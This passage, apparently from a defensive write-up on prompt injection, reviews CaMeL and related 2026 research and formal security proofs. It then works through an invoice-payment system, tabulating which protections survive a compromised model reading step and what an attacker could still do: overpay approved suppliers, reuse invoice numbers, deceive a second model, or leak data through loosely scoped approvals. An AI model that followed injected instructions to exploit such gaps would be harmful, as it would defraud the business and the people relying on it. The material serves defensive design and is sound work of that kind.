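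No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 either without CaMeL or with the extended version, and both results have a 95% interval that reaches 0.4%. But the result without CaMeL depends entirely on which attacks the benchmark includes, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against interpreting it as immunity. The extended version's design also gives reason to expect protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet. That reasoning covers only the sequence of actions, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules about where data could go.

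The protection made the systems less useful. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each assistant lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. The extended version lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average.

Other results from 2026 are more mixed. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on CaMeL and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, though this may not apply to the full system. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one model explores untrusted material and passes short hints to another that acts. This preserved much of the original system's usefulness and substantially reduced attacks, but it has no formal guarantee. Garby points out that a guarantee based on tracking data holds only where the data is tracked.

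Dongol proves security properties and has a computer check the proofs. One theorem covers systems that, before the model first reads untrusted text, permanently withdraw every tool an injection could use. Under stated assumptions, an injection into such a system can't leak anything the system wouldn't reveal in normal use. The theorem doesn't cover harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as a wrong payment. Dongol also notes that a system that blocks every action is trivially secure by this definition, so a system that meets it still needs a separate test of whether it does its job.

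### The invoice workflow with a compromised reading step

The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends planning for the worst case, in which an injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the system's tools. For the invoice company, this means assuming that an attacker can fill in the record by hand with anything the schema allows, and checking whether each protection still works.

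| Protection | Still works? | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Typed fields and a fixed list of suppliers | Yes | Enter any valid amount, date and supplier |
| No free text in commands | Yes | Write misleading text for a clerk to read |
| Account number taken from the approved list | Yes | Overpay a supplier on the list |
| Limits on payments | Yes | Take money up to the limit |
| Match with an open purchase order | Yes, within the tolerance | Have an order paid before delivery |
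| Check for repeated invoice numbers | No | Enter a new number |
| Usual range of amounts | Partly | Choose the top of the range |
| Second model or confidence score | No | Use a text that also deceives the model or raises the score |
| Measured failure rate | No | Send only invoices that cause failures |

The source of the account number makes the most difference. If the payment code uses the number in the record, the attacker can send money to any account. If the code uses the record only to identify the supplier and takes the account number from the approved list, the money can go only to an approved supplier. The number on the invoice is still useful, because a mismatch with the list is a good reason to send the invoice to a clerk.

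Typed fields work when they can't express a new instruction, so Jacob and colleagues let a quarantined model pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In the invoice record, the amount, currency, date and supplier can all take these forms. The invoice number is text, so the company should restrict it to a short string of letters and digits and have the code treat it only as data. If someone later added a free-text notes field and had another model summarise the notes, an injection could reach that model too.

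A limit on each payment isn't enough by itself. With a maximum of €3,000, a dishonest supplier on the approved list could still collect €150,000 from 50 invoices. Also limiting automatic payments to €10,000 per supplier per month would cap what that supplier could take, however many invoices it sent and however well its text deceived the models. Honest bills that took a supplier over the monthly limit would then go to a clerk.

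A clerk's approval should apply to one exact payee and amount. In one of Dongol's examples, a person approves each message before an assistant sends it. If the approval covers whatever message comes next, an injection can use it to send private data. Tying the approval to the exact wording prevents this, although the timing of the message could still reveal a little. The payment code should therefore show the clerk the payment it is about to make, not the model's description of it.

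These guarantees also depend on the code being correct and on the reading step being unable to change the supplier list or the limits. The list then becomes an obvious target for fraud. If an email asks to change a supplier's bank account, a person should confirm the change by calling a phone number already on file, and no model should be able to update the list.

None of this ensures that the amount on an invoice is right. A compromised reading step can still leave out the €200 credit, and the company can't use a failure rate to predict how often that will happen. It can, however, calculate the most it could lose. If that is too much, the task may not be a good use for a language model, according to advice quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.
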